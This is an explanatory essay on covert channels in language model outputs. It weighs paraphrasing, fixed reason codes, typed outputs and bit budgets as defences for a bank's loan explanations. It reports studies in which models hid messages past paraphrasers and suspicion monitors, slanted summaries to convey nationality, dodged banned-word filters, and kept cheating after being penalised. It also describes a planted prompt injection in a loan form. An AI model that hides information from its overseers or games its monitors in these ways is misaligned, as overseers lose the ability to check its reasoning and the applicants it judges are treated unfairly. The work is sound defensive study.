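Several methods hid multiple bits in each answer without noticeably lowering its quality, but paraphrasing almost always cut the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer. Two bits in an answer of about 750 characters is roughly 3 bits per kilobyte, the paper's headline figure. More than 1 bit survived paraphrasing only with the methods that damaged the answers most.

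The paraphraser did better when it also received the original question and an instruction to keep only what was relevant to that question. Messages that relied on irrelevant additions then mostly disappeared. This version also has an advantage for a bank, because a paraphraser told that the text should explain a loan refusal may drop the sentence about the fertility clinic, which it would repeat if it had to keep all the information.

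At 3 bits per kilobyte, the teacher's reason would carry about a third of a bit, so sending a Social Security number would take nearly 90 reasons instead of five. But that density may not apply to short texts, because a message hidden in an opening phrase takes up the same space in a long answer as in a short one. If each reason carried 2 bits, 15 reasons would be enough.

How much leakage the bank can accept depends on what a recipient could do with it. A companion post, also titled *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, considers a model that can read at most 100 kilobytes at once. At 2 bits per kilobyte, it would receive no more than 200 hidden bits, too few to explain a complicated software flaw. The post suggests measuring how many bits a harmful task needs by having models attempt it with limited communication. Revealing only the applicant's nationality would take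 far fewer bits.

Paraphrasing made the mathematics answers only slightly worse, a small loss compared with the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. However, the judge assessed how good the mathematical reasoning looked and ignored whether the final answer was correct. On the open-ended instructions, the loss from paraphrasing was 8%.

Paraphrasing can change figures, as an example in the paper's appendix shows. The original answer to a card problem gives a probability of 1/20, but the paraphrase gives 1/208 because the paraphraser redid a faulty multiplication. If the same thing happened to a loan reason, the teacher's letter could give a different margin from the original reason. The bank can prevent this by having a program check every figure in the rewritten reason against the application.

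### Explanations written from scratch

A paraphraser that is given the question could replace the text with its own answer, and the bank would then gain nothing from the stronger model's explanation. To test for this on the mathematics problems, Roger and Greenblatt compared paraphrasing with four other ways of removing hidden information.

The simplest of the four alternatives kept GPT-4's final answer and deleted the explanation. Another replaced the explanation with the same stock text every time. In the remaining two, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a new explanation. In one, it solved the problem alone, and the researchers then replaced its final answer with GPT-4's. In the other, it received GPT-4's answer as a hint before it started. The judge preferred the paraphrases that used the question to all four alternatives, and these paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo.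 The paraphraser was therefore preserving something useful from the original explanation.

With the hint method, the weaker model receives only the application and the verdict, so it can pass on at most the one bit in the verdict. But its explanation would not satisfy Regulation B for a bank, because it would only be a guess about another model's decision, whereas a paraphrase at least starts from what the deciding model wrote.

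### Why the paraphraser has to be weaker

A paraphraser is meant to preserve a text's meaning, so one that can read a hidden message may carry it into the new version. Roger and Greenblatt therefore want a paraphraser too weak to read the message, so they paired GPT-3.5-Turbo, as the paraphraser, with GPT-4. They argue that a weaker model can still paraphrase well because rewriting an answer is often easier than producing one.

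Choosing a paraphraser involves a trade-off, which *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) describes for reasoning traces. A weak paraphraser may miss important things, while a strong one, such as a copy of the model under suspicion, may itself be misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and help the suspected model. The bank should therefore not use its loan model to rewrite that model's own reasons.

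Roger and Greenblatt estimate how much information can leak past a weak paraphraser. Suppose the decoder and the paraphraser each detect an n-bit message with probability q, independently. The message gets through only if the decoder detects it and the paraphraser does not, so the average leak is about nq(1 − q), or 7.5 bits for a 30-bit message when q is one half. Invented acronyms can get through this way because a paraphraser that doesn't recognize one as fake will copy it.

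One remedy is to have a model score each answer for suspicious content and penalize high scores. This caught the blatant acronyms. But when the encoder checked its own answers with the same scorer and replaced the suspicious ones with innocent text, it avoided the penalty and still got an average of 2 bits past the paraphraser.

The test also assumed that developers would train the paraphraser after finalizing the model whose text it rewrites. Roger and Greenblatt therefore left out attacks that such training would stop, including instructions aimed at the paraphraser, so the test did not cover Metere's concern about hijacking. A bank that upgrades its loan model every few months but keeps an old paraphraser would lose the advantage of training the paraphraser last.

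Roger and Greenblatt concede that rewriting may damage the text too much if the best models become far more capable than the best model that can be trusted to paraphrase. This is a bigger problem for code or scientific papers than for an explanation of a loan decision, which a small model can restate easily.

### Choices a paraphraser cannot undo

Some choices are difficult to rewrite even when the paraphraser identifies them as suspicious. Roger and Greenblatt describe an example chosen to illustrate an abstract idea. The choice may carry a message, but a weak model may be unable to find another example that works. A large prime number for a cryptographic program is harder still to replace, since the paraphraser would have to generate a new one. In code, the paraphraser may not analyze the program well enough to determine whether it can safely swap two steps.

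Roger and Greenblatt propose penalizing unusual choices, for instance by expecting the model to use the standard example of a phenomenon or a prime from a common library. Sheffield and colleagues describe a stronger paraphraser that would replace a 20-digit number with a random one if nothing in the context explained it. Neither remedy helps much with the reason given for refusing the loan, because its figures come from the application. The model can still choose whether to cite the teacher's expenses or her employment, and the paraphraser cannot swap one for the other without changing the stated reason for refusal.

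This is a meaning-level channel, which hides information in the content of the text, such as the choice of facts or the judgments made about them. Later tests, including one by Anwar and colleagues, showed that such signals can survive rewriting. Roger and Greenblatt also warn that advanced models might find hiding methods that researchers would not think of, so their figures may understate how much hidden information a future model could get through rewriting.

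### What rewriting does to the meaning

Even an honest paraphraser can change how certain a claim sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. Depending on the model and subject, between 24% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In the medical sentences, a Claude 4.5 model had raised certainty in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. Better instructions reduced these changes but did not eliminate them.

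These rates are rough because a model made the judgments, and the human annotators who checked it often disagreed with one another about certainty. The shift toward greater certainty is still a concern for a bank. If the model writes that the teacher "may struggle" to repay and the paraphraser changes this to "cannot repay", her letter will misstate the grounds for the decision. The paraphraser should run once, not at every handoff between agents.

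Rewriting can also hurt performance when the model itself reads the text later. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) paraphrased the partly finished reasoning traces of nine open-weight models and let the models continue. They recovered from most kinds of interference, but paraphrasing removed phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which help a model catch its mistakes, and accuracy fell. In *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026), paraphrasing an agent's reasoning history at about the same length cut its successes from 68 to 59 out of 69. Training may reduce this loss. Sheffield and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on its Mythos model, in which a base model trained on paraphrased traces performed about as well as one trained on the originals.

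These results concern reasoning traces. A reason that the loan model never rereads would not have this problem, and it would also be cheap to rewrite. Roger and Greenblatt report that in October 2023, paraphrasing GPT-4's output with GPT-3.5-Turbo added only 5% to the price, but 50% to the waiting time. Protecting a trace costs more because, as Sheffield and colleagues explain, it has to be paraphrased often. If it were paraphrased only at the end, the model could already have used its hidden steps and stated the result in plain words.

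Sheffield and colleagues also see a reason to sometimes read the original text. A model may mention something true and revealing that its task did not require, and a paraphraser may delete it. The bank could keep the originals in an archive open to its auditors but not to any agent or outside vendor.

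## The case for limiting the field to a countable set of answers

Even after paraphrasing, a loan reason may hold some hidden information, and the bank has only an experimental estimate of how much. Security engineers in Lampson's tradition ask for more than that. They treat a channel as safe only if they know its capacity, and they would rather remove the free text than guess what it carries. The bank could do this by writing a list of permitted reasons in advance and having the model choose one. Each entry on the list is a reason code. The teacher's refusal might then look like this, with R04 standing for "expenses too high for income":

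```
{
  "verdict": "deny",
  "reason_code": "R04"
}
```

The bank can count every output this format allows. If there are N possible outputs, one decision can carry at most log₂ N bits, however capable the model is and whatever code it shares with a reader.

The aim is to set a known limit on how much information the field can carry, and that limit need not be zero. For ordinary software, engineers can sometimes guarantee that secret data has no effect on public output. *GIF* (2026) argues that this standard is too strict for language models, because any token may weakly affect any later one, and proposes measuring the flow of information instead. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly suggests labels that estimate how much information each output carries about each input. Counting the possible outputs is cruder but requires no measurements of the model.

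Some designers leave out the reason. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a privacy filter in which a model compares an agent's outgoing text with protected records. The model answers with one word, SAFE or BLOCKED, because an explanation could leak the records.

### Smuggled data and smuggled instructions

A free-text reason can carry data out of the bank and instructions to the next agent that reads it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft write in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that outputs with a low capacity are "less useful to deliver prompt injection payloads or exfiltrate information".

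A prompt injection is an instruction planted in text that a model reads. For example, a dishonest loan applicant might write, in the box for the purpose of the loan, that any system handling the file must confirm approval. If the loan model repeats that sentence in its reason, the letter-writing agent may follow it and send a letter of approval. If the loan model can only choose from a fixed list of reason codes, it cannot pass the sentence on, because no code contains it.

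Blocking instructions is easier than preventing data leaks. Instructions require words, so a field that accepts only numbers will block them. But if the field has no maximum value, a number can still carry a secret. A 128-bit encryption key fits in 39 digits.

Two papers set different limits for this reason. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) aims to stop injected instructions, so it allows whole numbers of any size but limits the length of lists, since a long list of numbers could encode a sentence. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev et al., 2026) also aims to protect confidential data. When its system reads untrusted material in isolation, it can return true or false, numbers within a set range, items from a fixed list, and limited combinations of these, but not free text or unbounded numbers. The bank needs the stricter rule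 because it faces both injected instructions and leaks of confidential data.

### How Microsoft's system limits an answer

Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES for agents that read material from outsiders and also take actions with real consequences. Its planner, the part that decides what to do next, can work without reading the outside material directly. Suppose the teacher uploads a letter from her school, and the bank's agent has to find out whether it confirms a permanent job. FIDES could handle the letter in six steps:

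1. The software labels the letter as untrusted, because an outsider wrote it, and records who may read it.
2. It stores the letter in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner sends a question about the letter to an isolated model, along with an output schema that allows only true or false. The isolated model has no tools, so it cannot carry out any instructions in the letter.
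4. As the isolated model writes its answer, the software blocks every token that would break the schema. This technique is called constrained decoding.
5. The software gives the answer a label that combines the letter's security label with the answer's type.
6. The planner opens the answer. Before it can take an action that depends on the answer, a fixed rule checks the label. The rule can accept a true-or-false answer from an untrusted source while refusing a string from the same source.

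Costa and colleagues rank the types by how much information they can carry. A true-or-false value can carry 1 bit, a choice from a list of k items can carry log₂(k) bits, and a string has no fixed bound unless someone limits its length. With a true-or-false field, the planner would receive only "true" or "false" from the school's letter, even if the letter contained a page of hostile instructions.

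The labels also control where information may go. If the outside vendor may read the teacher's bank statement but not her clinic bill, any text that draws on both may go only to the bank. The software enforces this without inspecting the text, so it would keep both the sentence about the fertility clinic and any hidden version of it out of the vendor's log. It would also keep out every harmless reason based on the same file.

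A reason code could avoid this problem. The bank could write a rule that lets a choice from a short list reach the vendor even when it blocks the full text. Checking that an answer has the right type does not make it safe to publish, though. Kravchenko and colleagues insist that someone explicitly decide whether to share the choice, because a fixed list is "still a low-bandwidth channel".

### Tests of labels and typed answers

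Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging, and 36 tasks that an attacker tries to make the agent perform. With GPT-4o as the model and no security rules, an ordinary planner let through 152 attacks and FIDES let through 21. With the rules on, no attack succeeded against any planner.

The rules made the agents less useful. Without attacks or rules, the ordinary planner completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four settings. With the rules, it completed 42% and FIDES completed 50%. When the agents used OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary planner under the rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

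These results support the labels and rules more than the typed answers. The researchers tested a version without constrained decoding, because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it. *MAS-Guard* (2026), by another team, comes closer to the design described above. It rebuilds FIDES so that only true-or-false answers and choices from a list can reach the planner during a task.

Jacob and colleagues tested typed answers with three agents that had to act on untrusted text. The shopping agent received two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, and the calendar agent received a list of possible meeting times. The bug-fixing agent received the bug type, chosen from a list of 52, along with file and line numbers and a few other details in fixed formats. The shopping and calendar agents used GPT-4o, and the bug-fixing agent used GPT-5.2.

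| Agent | Tasks completed, free text | Tasks completed, typed answers | Attacks that succeeded, free text | Attacks that succeeded, typed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and calendar agents did as well with typed answers as without them. The bug-fixing agent did much worse, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to how much explanation in ordinary language a bug report contains. They also had to experiment a good deal to find a workable format for it. Explaining a loan refusal is probably more like shopping than bug fixing, because the bank knows in advance which facts it considers. However, a reason code still gives an auditor less to check than a sentence does.

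Labels protect only against what the rules cover. Kravchenko and colleagues retested the version of FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework, using two configurations of their own. On one benchmark, where their prompts encouraged the agents to follow planted instructions, 5% to 31% of attacks succeeded. On simulated office tasks, 26% to 35% succeeded. Their own system, APPA, let through none of 1,320 attacks. However, the FIDES rules they tested did not specify, for example, exactly who could receive a document or which steps had to come first. The comparison is therefore better evidence about those rules than about FIDES in general.

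Kravchenko and colleagues also report that the latest models resist AgentDojo's attacks with no defense. This makes the original FIDES result less impressive, but there is still a case for a hard limit. A model's resistance is probabilistic, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that broke a dozen probabilistic defenses. A field that accepts only true or false carries at most one bit, even if an attacker fully controls the model that fills it.

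Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of FIDES's designers, argue that the usual comparison also overstates how much strict rules reduce an agent's usefulness. It treats a blocked action as a failure, whereas many companies already have a person approve every risky action. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent under that policy needed about 48 approvals in a run of AgentDojo. FIDES, which asked for approval only when an action broke a rule, needed about 19. It also completed 50% of the tasks without any approval, compared with 24% for the ordinary agent.

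### Counting the bits

Suppose the bank uses two verdicts and 12 reason codes, and the software accepts any combination. There are 2 × 12 = 24 possible outputs, so one decision carries at most log₂(24), or about 4.6 bits. If approvals have no reason code, there are only 13 outputs and the maximum is about 3.7 bits.

The figure for free text is much higher. Roger and Greenblatt measured the entropy of answers written by Llama2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from 2023. They calculated how uncertain the choice of each token was and added up these values over the answer. The average was 783 bits for general instructions and 521 bits for mathematics problems. They measured only this model, and the wording of other models may vary more or less.

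To be undetectable, or perfectly secure in Cachin's sense, a sender must choose among the answers the model could have given anyway, with their usual frequencies. The hidden message can then be no longer than the entropy of the answer. A sender willing to risk detection can exceed this limit, so it does not bound what the field can carry.

Both averages come to a little over 0.6 bits per character. At that density, the teacher's original reason could hold about 70 hidden bits, roughly 15 times as many as the coded version.

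Suppose an attacker wants to steal a 128-bit encryption key that the agent can read. The table shows how many loan decisions this would take in different formats.

| What the model may write | Bits per decision | Decisions needed for the key | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 1 | 128 | Firm maximum |
| Verdict and one of 12 codes | 4.6 | 28 | Firm maximum |
| Approval, or refusal with one to four codes in a fixed order | 9.6 | 14 | Firm maximum |
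| Approval, or refusal with one to four codes in any order | 13.7 | 10 | Firm maximum |
| A one-kilobyte reason in the model's own words | About 600 | 1 | Estimate from entropy |
| A one-kilobyte reason after paraphrasing | 3 | 43 | Estimate from experiments |

The third and fourth rows show how quickly the capacity of a fixed list can grow. A bank may want to give up to four reasons, since American regulators consider more than four unlikely to help. There are 793 ways to choose between one and four codes from a list of 12, which more than doubles the capacity of a single code. If the model can also choose their order, the capacity rises by another 4 bits. The bank can remove those 4 bits without losing any of the reasons by sorting the codes.

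If the estimate of 3 bits per kilobyte is right, paraphrased text leaks less than the fixed list of codes. The attacker needs 28 coded decisions but 43 paraphrased reasons, each a full kilobyte long. If the reasons were as short as the teacher's, the attacker would need about 370 decisions.

However, that estimate depends on the hiding methods that Roger and Greenblatt tried, and a future model could use better ones. The 4.6-bit figure follows from the number of possible outputs, so a better hiding method cannot raise it. A bank that needs a guarantee should prefer the list, even though paraphrasing may well leak less on average.

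Rounding gives a similar guarantee for numbers. Metere uses it for images, whose average brightness can carry a signal. The software adjusts each image's average brightness to one of B fixed levels, so it can carry at most log₂(B) bits, or 3 bits with the default of eight levels. The bank could do the same with a credit risk score. Replacing a score from 0 to 100 with one of eight risk bands would reduce what the field can carry from up to 6.7 bits to at most 3.

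### Budgets that refill

Even with a firm limit on how much each decision can leak, the total can be large. Schroeder de Witt (2026) points out in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that an observer can recover at most the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of messages. A bank that makes 500 coded decisions a day could leak up to 2,292 bits daily, enough for 17 encryption keys.

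Metere proposes software that keeps a budget of bits for each destination and refills it at a set rate. For each message, the software deducts the number of bits it estimates the message could be hiding. Once the budget runs out, the software delays or cancels further suspicious messages to that destination.

For example, the bank could give the vendor a bucket that holds 46 bits and refills at 4.6 bits an hour. The vendor could receive ten coded decisions at once, then one an hour. It could receive at most 156 bits in the first 24 hours, and this maximum total would grow by 110 bits each day after that.

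Such a budget works better with codes than with free text, because the software can count exactly 4.6 bits for each code. With free text, it has to estimate how much each message could hide. Metere's scanner can do this for obvious cases, such as a block of base64, which represents binary data as ordinary characters and carries at most 6 bits per character. Information hidden in the choice of synonyms or facts is much harder to measure.

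The example also shows why budgets are hard to use. A vendor that hosts the bank's logs needs all 500 decisions, but a budget of 110 bits a day would let through only 24. To protect a 128-bit key for a year, the bank would have to limit the vendor to about a third of a bit a day, which is less than one verdict carries. Budgets therefore suit recipients that need few messages, such as an outside consultant who reviews a handful of cases.

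For everyone else, the bank would do better to send less. If the vendor only needs to know how busy the system is, the bank could send the number of refusals once a day. With 500 applications a day, that number has 501 possible values and carries at most 9 bits. Stealing the key would then take at least 15 days, and the model would have to manipulate the total number of refusals.

The bank would also need an overall limit, because separate limits for each recipient do not help much if two recipients share what they receive or if a hijacked agent can keep inventing new addresses. Metere limits how many destinations the software tracks, but mainly to stop an attacker from exhausting its memory.

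### Signals in the verdict and outside it

Without free text, the model could still use the verdict itself as a signal, approving one applicant to send a 1 and refusing the next to send a 0. The 4.6-bit limit already includes this, but the bank may reasonably object that the verdict is the one thing it cannot remove.

However, a model that signals through verdicts has to change its decisions. Swapping "little room" for "limited room" doesn't affect anyone's application, but to use all 4.6 bits, the model has to approve half of all applicants and choose the reasons at random, which the bank would soon notice. Suppose the bank normally approves 80% of applicants, gives no code for approvals and uses the 12 codes equally often for refusals. A model that keeps to this pattern can send at most 1.4 bits per decision on average, so it would need at least 89 decisions to leak the key.

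Checking individual decisions reduces the leak further. If a reviewer would accept either verdict in only one application out of ten, the verdicts can carry at most 0.1 bits per application on average without a visible mistake. A program can also check whether a code is true, for instance by comparing the teacher's expenses with her income. If three codes are true of her, the choice among them carries at most 1.6 bits. These lower limits are only as reliable as the checks behind them, but the limit of 4.6 bits holds without any checks.

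The problem is more serious when the attacker wants to change the verdict rather than steal the data. A forged letter from a school could cause the isolated model to answer "true" when the applicant has no job, and that single bit might secure the loan. Jacob and colleagues and Kravchenko and colleagues both acknowledge that a manipulated model can still choose a wrong answer from the permitted ones. In the shopping test, the agent used the median score across all the reviews, so one dishonest review had little effect. A bank with only one letter cannot do this and would have to call the school to verify it.

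Schroeder de Witt also argues that capable agents could deliberately use a small remaining capacity to leak the most damaging part of a secret, so limiting the number of bits they leak does not necessarily limit the harm.

Finally, the bank's count of possible answers does not include every way the model can send information. If ten decisions go out in a batch and the model chooses their order, the order can add almost half as much information as the decisions themselves carry. The bank can prevent this by sorting the decisions by application number. Costa and colleagues state that FIDES's guarantee does not cover timing or what an observer could infer from the sequence of the agent's actions.

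Timing is harder to control than order, but Metere's tests suggest it can be done. Rounding each message's release time left about a fifth of the timing channel open. Releasing messages at fixed intervals closed it, because the gaps between them no longer depended on when the agent had sent them. For a bank, that could mean holding every decision until the next hourly batch, a delay that would matter little to someone waiting for a letter.

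## Whether models hide information in their explanations

Paraphrasing and reason codes both have drawbacks for the bank, so whether they are worth using depends partly on how likely a model is to hide anything in its reasons.

This question has three parts: whether models can hide information in their explanations when taught or told to, whether training can produce this behavior unintentionally, and whether deployed models do it. Evidence on one part does not settle the others.

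### A hidden note in the opening sentence

Roger and Greenblatt taught a model to use encoded reasoning in the same 2023 paper that tested paraphrasing. They needed a task that GPT-3.5-Turbo could do well only by reasoning first, so they adapted a set of political questions on which models tend to tell users what they want to hear. Each question came with a short biography that revealed the user's politics indirectly. A user might say that he was born in 1960 and liked the president elected when he was 20. To agree with him, the model has to work out that the election was in 1980, recall that Ronald Reagan won it, and infer that the user is probably conservative.

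GPT-3.5-Turbo could not do this task without writing out the steps. Roger and Greenblatt fine-tuned (further trained) several versions of it on 2,000 examples each. One version answered directly and another reasoned openly first. A third began its answer with one of 18 stock sentences, each standing for a different US presidential election from 1952 to 2020. To the user, the sentence looked like a harmless introduction, but the model could treat it as a note of the election year and use it to choose the answer.

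The version with coded openings matched the users' views significantly more often than the version that answered directly, and nothing in its answers showed that it had inferred anyone's politics. As a control, the researchers trained another version to open with one of the same 18 sentences at random. This control did no better than the direct version, so the gain came from the code, not the extra words. In two of six training runs, however, the model never learned to use the code accurately.

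The code appeared in the visible answer, so the experiment resembles a case where a model writes its reason for a loan decision before giving the decision. A choice among 18 openings carries about 4.2 bits, and even a short reason could carry that much. But Roger and Greenblatt supplied both the code and the worked examples, and the model had to store only one fact. The result shows that a model can use a code it is given, but not that it can invent one.

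### Passing a message is easier than reasoning in secret

Much stronger models have appeared since then. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025), Zolkowski and colleagues tested leading models without training them for the task. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) reports that those models could hide a message in ordinary text, but that their best result on hidden reasoning was tracking a two-valued variable through a few updates. Schulz and colleagues repeated the experiment and concluded that even this small gain probably did not come from hidden reasoning.

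They then compared three skills. A model can hide a message that someone gives it. It can reason in an unreadable format without trying to disguise the fact. Or it can reason inside text that seems to be about something else, which is encoded reasoning in the full sense. (Schulz and colleagues call this "steganographic reasoning" and use "encoded reasoning" for the undisguised kind.)

The researchers switched off the models' private reasoning traces and studied the visible output, so their results are directly relevant to justification fields. In the main test, a model answered an ordinary question while doing a hidden calculation, such as a running count, and recorded each intermediate result in its answer. For comparison, they gave the model the results and asked it only to hide them. Another model, GPT-5-mini, rated how suspicious each answer looked.

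Schulz and colleagues first gave eight models instructions and a few examples. Several combinations of model and hiding method passed on a given message accurately without looking suspicious. When the model also had to do the calculation, almost no combination was both accurate and unsuspicious. Typically the first few results were right and the rest were no better than guesses. The researchers think the models worked out the first few steps silently and then wrote them down, so they were still only passing on a message. The study excluded Claude models because they often refused to try.

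Training widened the gap between the skills:

| Skill | Reinforcement learning, one model | Training on correct examples, six models |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a given message | Nearly perfect within about 100 steps | 300 to 2,100 steps |
| Unreadable reasoning, undisguised | Nearly perfect almost at once | 200 steps or fewer |
| Encoded reasoning | 69% accurate after 760 steps (guessing gives 50%) | 900 to 10,200 steps in six of eleven tests, not learned in the other five |

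Schulz and colleagues suggest that encoded reasoning is hard because, for each token, the model must read back its last hidden result, work out the next one, hide it, and continue the visible answer, all at once. They did not test this explanation.

The exception was a type of packing puzzle in which the model tries several ways to fill a bag of limited capacity and is free to choose which combinations to try. Models learned encoded reasoning on this task under every training method. With instructions and examples alone, GPT-5.5 got the hidden calculation right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without written steps. None of the other eight models in this test succeeded. In another run, the researchers described an encoding to a large Qwen model but rewarded it only for the final hidden answer. Within 30 training steps, it was using the encoding and answering every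 problem correctly, while a smaller Qwen model stayed at chance.

To check whether the successful models were using their hidden notes, the researchers changed one recorded value. Beyond the first three or four steps, no model recovered the correct sequence. Most carried the error forward, as would be expected if they were relying on the notes.

The packing puzzle leaves the model many arbitrary choices. The reason given for a loan decision leaves fewer, but the model can still choose the order of the facts and whether to call a margin "small" or "thin". The reason is probably too short to hide a long calculation, but the model doesn't need one to pass a message to an outside vendor. The difficulty of encoded reasoning therefore does little to reassure a bank that worries about leaks.

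The limits found so far on models' ability to hide information may not last. Schulz and colleagues gave the leading models only instructions and examples, and used their stronger methods mostly on smaller models. When models differed in whether they learned encoded reasoning, the more capable ones tended to succeed. However, all the models were explicitly instructed or trained to hide something, so the results estimate what models can do and are only weak evidence of what they will do unasked.

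### How ordinary training slanted the loan summaries

In the Google DeepMind loan experiment, the model learned to convey nationality because of how it was scored, although nobody gave it a code or told it to hide anything.

Farquhar and colleagues generated each applicant's income at random and set the expenses close to it. They labeled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of the labels. They assigned nationalities after the reversal, making every applicant labeled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labeled "reject" English.

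The model earned one point for a decision that matched the label and lost one for a decision that did not. If it ignored nationality and relied on cash flow, it would be right 70% of the time, and its average reward would be

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

If it knew the nationality, it could earn 1. The monitor graded each summary from 0 to 10 for any discussion of nationality, including very indirect hints, and the researchers turned the grade into a penalty of up to one point. The model therefore had three options:

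| What the summary does | Monitor's penalty | Best average reward for the decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves nationality out | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Makes nationality part of the analysis | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conveys nationality through tone | Under 0.002 | Up to 1 | Up to about 1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which the researchers ran five times, found the third option.

The tone depended partly on which facts the model stressed. One applicant, a veterinary technician, earned $52,310 and spent $47,721, a better margin than the teacher's. The trained model's summary called the expenses "substantial" and noted that the file contained no credit history or loan purpose. A reviewer who checked the summary against the file would find no false statement. But none of the synthetic applications contained a credit history or loan purpose, so the model could cite the omission as a weakness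 for one applicant and leave it out for another.

The slant worked because ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early step credit for rewards that come later. If a gloomy summary of an English applicant's finances leads to a correct rejection, training reinforces the summary as well as the rejection. The researchers' alternative, MONA, trains each step only on its own score. The summary's reward then comes only from the monitor and doesn't depend on the decision, so a slanted summary has no advantage over a neutral one.

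With the same data and monitor, the MONA-trained model scored about 0.4, the most it could earn without using nationality. The ordinary model scored higher because it discriminated by nationality, so a bank that compared the two only on their scores would have chosen the discriminatory model.

MONA works only if the score for the summary does not depend on what happens next. In a variation, Farquhar and colleagues had a second, fixed model make a decision from each summary, then scored the summary by whether that decision matched the label. The tone of the summaries began to convey nationality again. A bank could easily make the same mistake by rewarding reasons that help a second reader reach the "right" verdict, because that sounds like a sensible measure of a good explanation.

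The researchers also measured how much the model's two steps came to coordinate with each other. Early in ordinary training, an untrained copy that read the summaries decided almost as well as the trained model. By the end, the copy earned only about half as much reward as the trained model.

The experiment is the best evidence that normal training can create a covert channel, but the researchers designed it to make that likely. In real loan data, no forbidden fact would predict the outcome perfectly, so the model would gain less by conveying one. The run with the reversed penalty suggests that the reward for correct verdicts caused the slant and that the monitor failed to stop it.

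Training cannot reward a reason for influencing a verdict that came before it, but could still reward the reason for influencing later events. Suppose the bank trained its loan model and its letter-writing agent together and rewarded both when applicants did not complain. The loan model could then learn to write reasons that influence the letter, even though its decision was already final.

### Why penalizing words can hide reasoning

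Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, give clearer evidence about the effect of penalties. They studied written reasoning that comes before an answer, not justifications that come after it. Their small models earned a reward of the form

reward = score for the answer − penalty for the reasoning text,

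where the penalty rose with the number of forbidden words or symbols in the reasoning.

In one task, a model multiplied two numbers and lost reward for writing the multiplication sign. It kept multiplying but wrote the word "times" instead. When researchers banned that and several other words, it used a dot. They then banned about 70 alternatives, and it used a Unicode character that looks almost the same as the original sign.

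In another task, the model had to follow a coin through a series of flips without writing "heads", "tails" or their initials. In the successful run, it replaced them with two letters that had no obvious connection to either word. To test whether the letters mattered, Skaf and colleagues wrote the start of the model's reasoning themselves, with the first letter fixed in advance. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, barely better than chance. When they supplied the same opening without the letter, accuracy stayed at 98%, which showed that the model was relying on its substitute letters to reach the answer.

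The researchers made a code easier for the model to find, though nobody suggested one. They introduced the penalties in stages, after the model had started to learn the task, and penalized very short responses so that it could not just stop reasoning. Even so, only one of the three main coin-flip runs succeeded within six hours.

In a third task, models answered questions about what characters in a story believed, and lost reward for using certain characters' names. They began to use nicknames and other substitutes, and did the same for names that had never appeared in training. Their accuracy stayed roughly the same. So if a bank penalizes its model for naming a few nationalities, the model might stop naming others as well. Skaf and colleagues worry that a trivial penalty, for instance on swearing, could teach a model to conceal more serious things, though they did not test this.

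Researchers disagree about how well the models hid information. Skaf and colleagues call the result steganographic because their monitor could not detect it, but the monitor only searched for forbidden strings. Schulz and colleagues object that the reasoning remained legible. A person who read the coin-flip solutions would soon work out what the two letters meant. The experiments show that a model can learn to get around a list of banned words, which is a much weaker result than deceiving a careful reader.

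A bank's compliance team might well use a word list to filter the reasons a loan model gives. Suppose the bank rewards the model for predicting which loans people will repay, and deducts points when the filter finds a forbidden topic in the reason. A model that relies on nationality can avoid the deduction by no longer using it, which may make its predictions worse. It can also keep using nationality and describe it in words that aren't on the list, which leaves its predictions unchanged. The filter scores both the same, so the reward for accurate predictions favors hiding the use of nationality.

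Training usually rewards correct answers, but it may also penalize the steps that lead to them because they make the text too long or users dislike them. Roger and Greenblatt described this conflict in 2023. Skaf and colleagues add that developers have commercial and legal reasons to make reasoning look acceptable. They cite an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), in which a model penalized for writing about a particular form of cheating stopped writing about it but continued to cheat.

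How a model conceals information depends on whether it needs the text to reach its answer. The coin-flip model had to record the state of the coin somewhere, so it needed a substitute for the forbidden words. A loan model that writes its reason after the verdict can satisfy the filter by leaving things out. If the bank grades these reasons by how they look, it should therefore expect omissions more than coded language.

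Justification fields are probably under more training pressure than private traces. Developers routinely train visible answers to suit users, while Schulz and colleagues say that current training puts little direct pressure on traces.

Models can also form a covert channel without further training. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that some pairs of recent models learned over repeated exchanges to pass on a confidential fact, although their instructions prohibited disclosing it.

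### What developers report about deployed models

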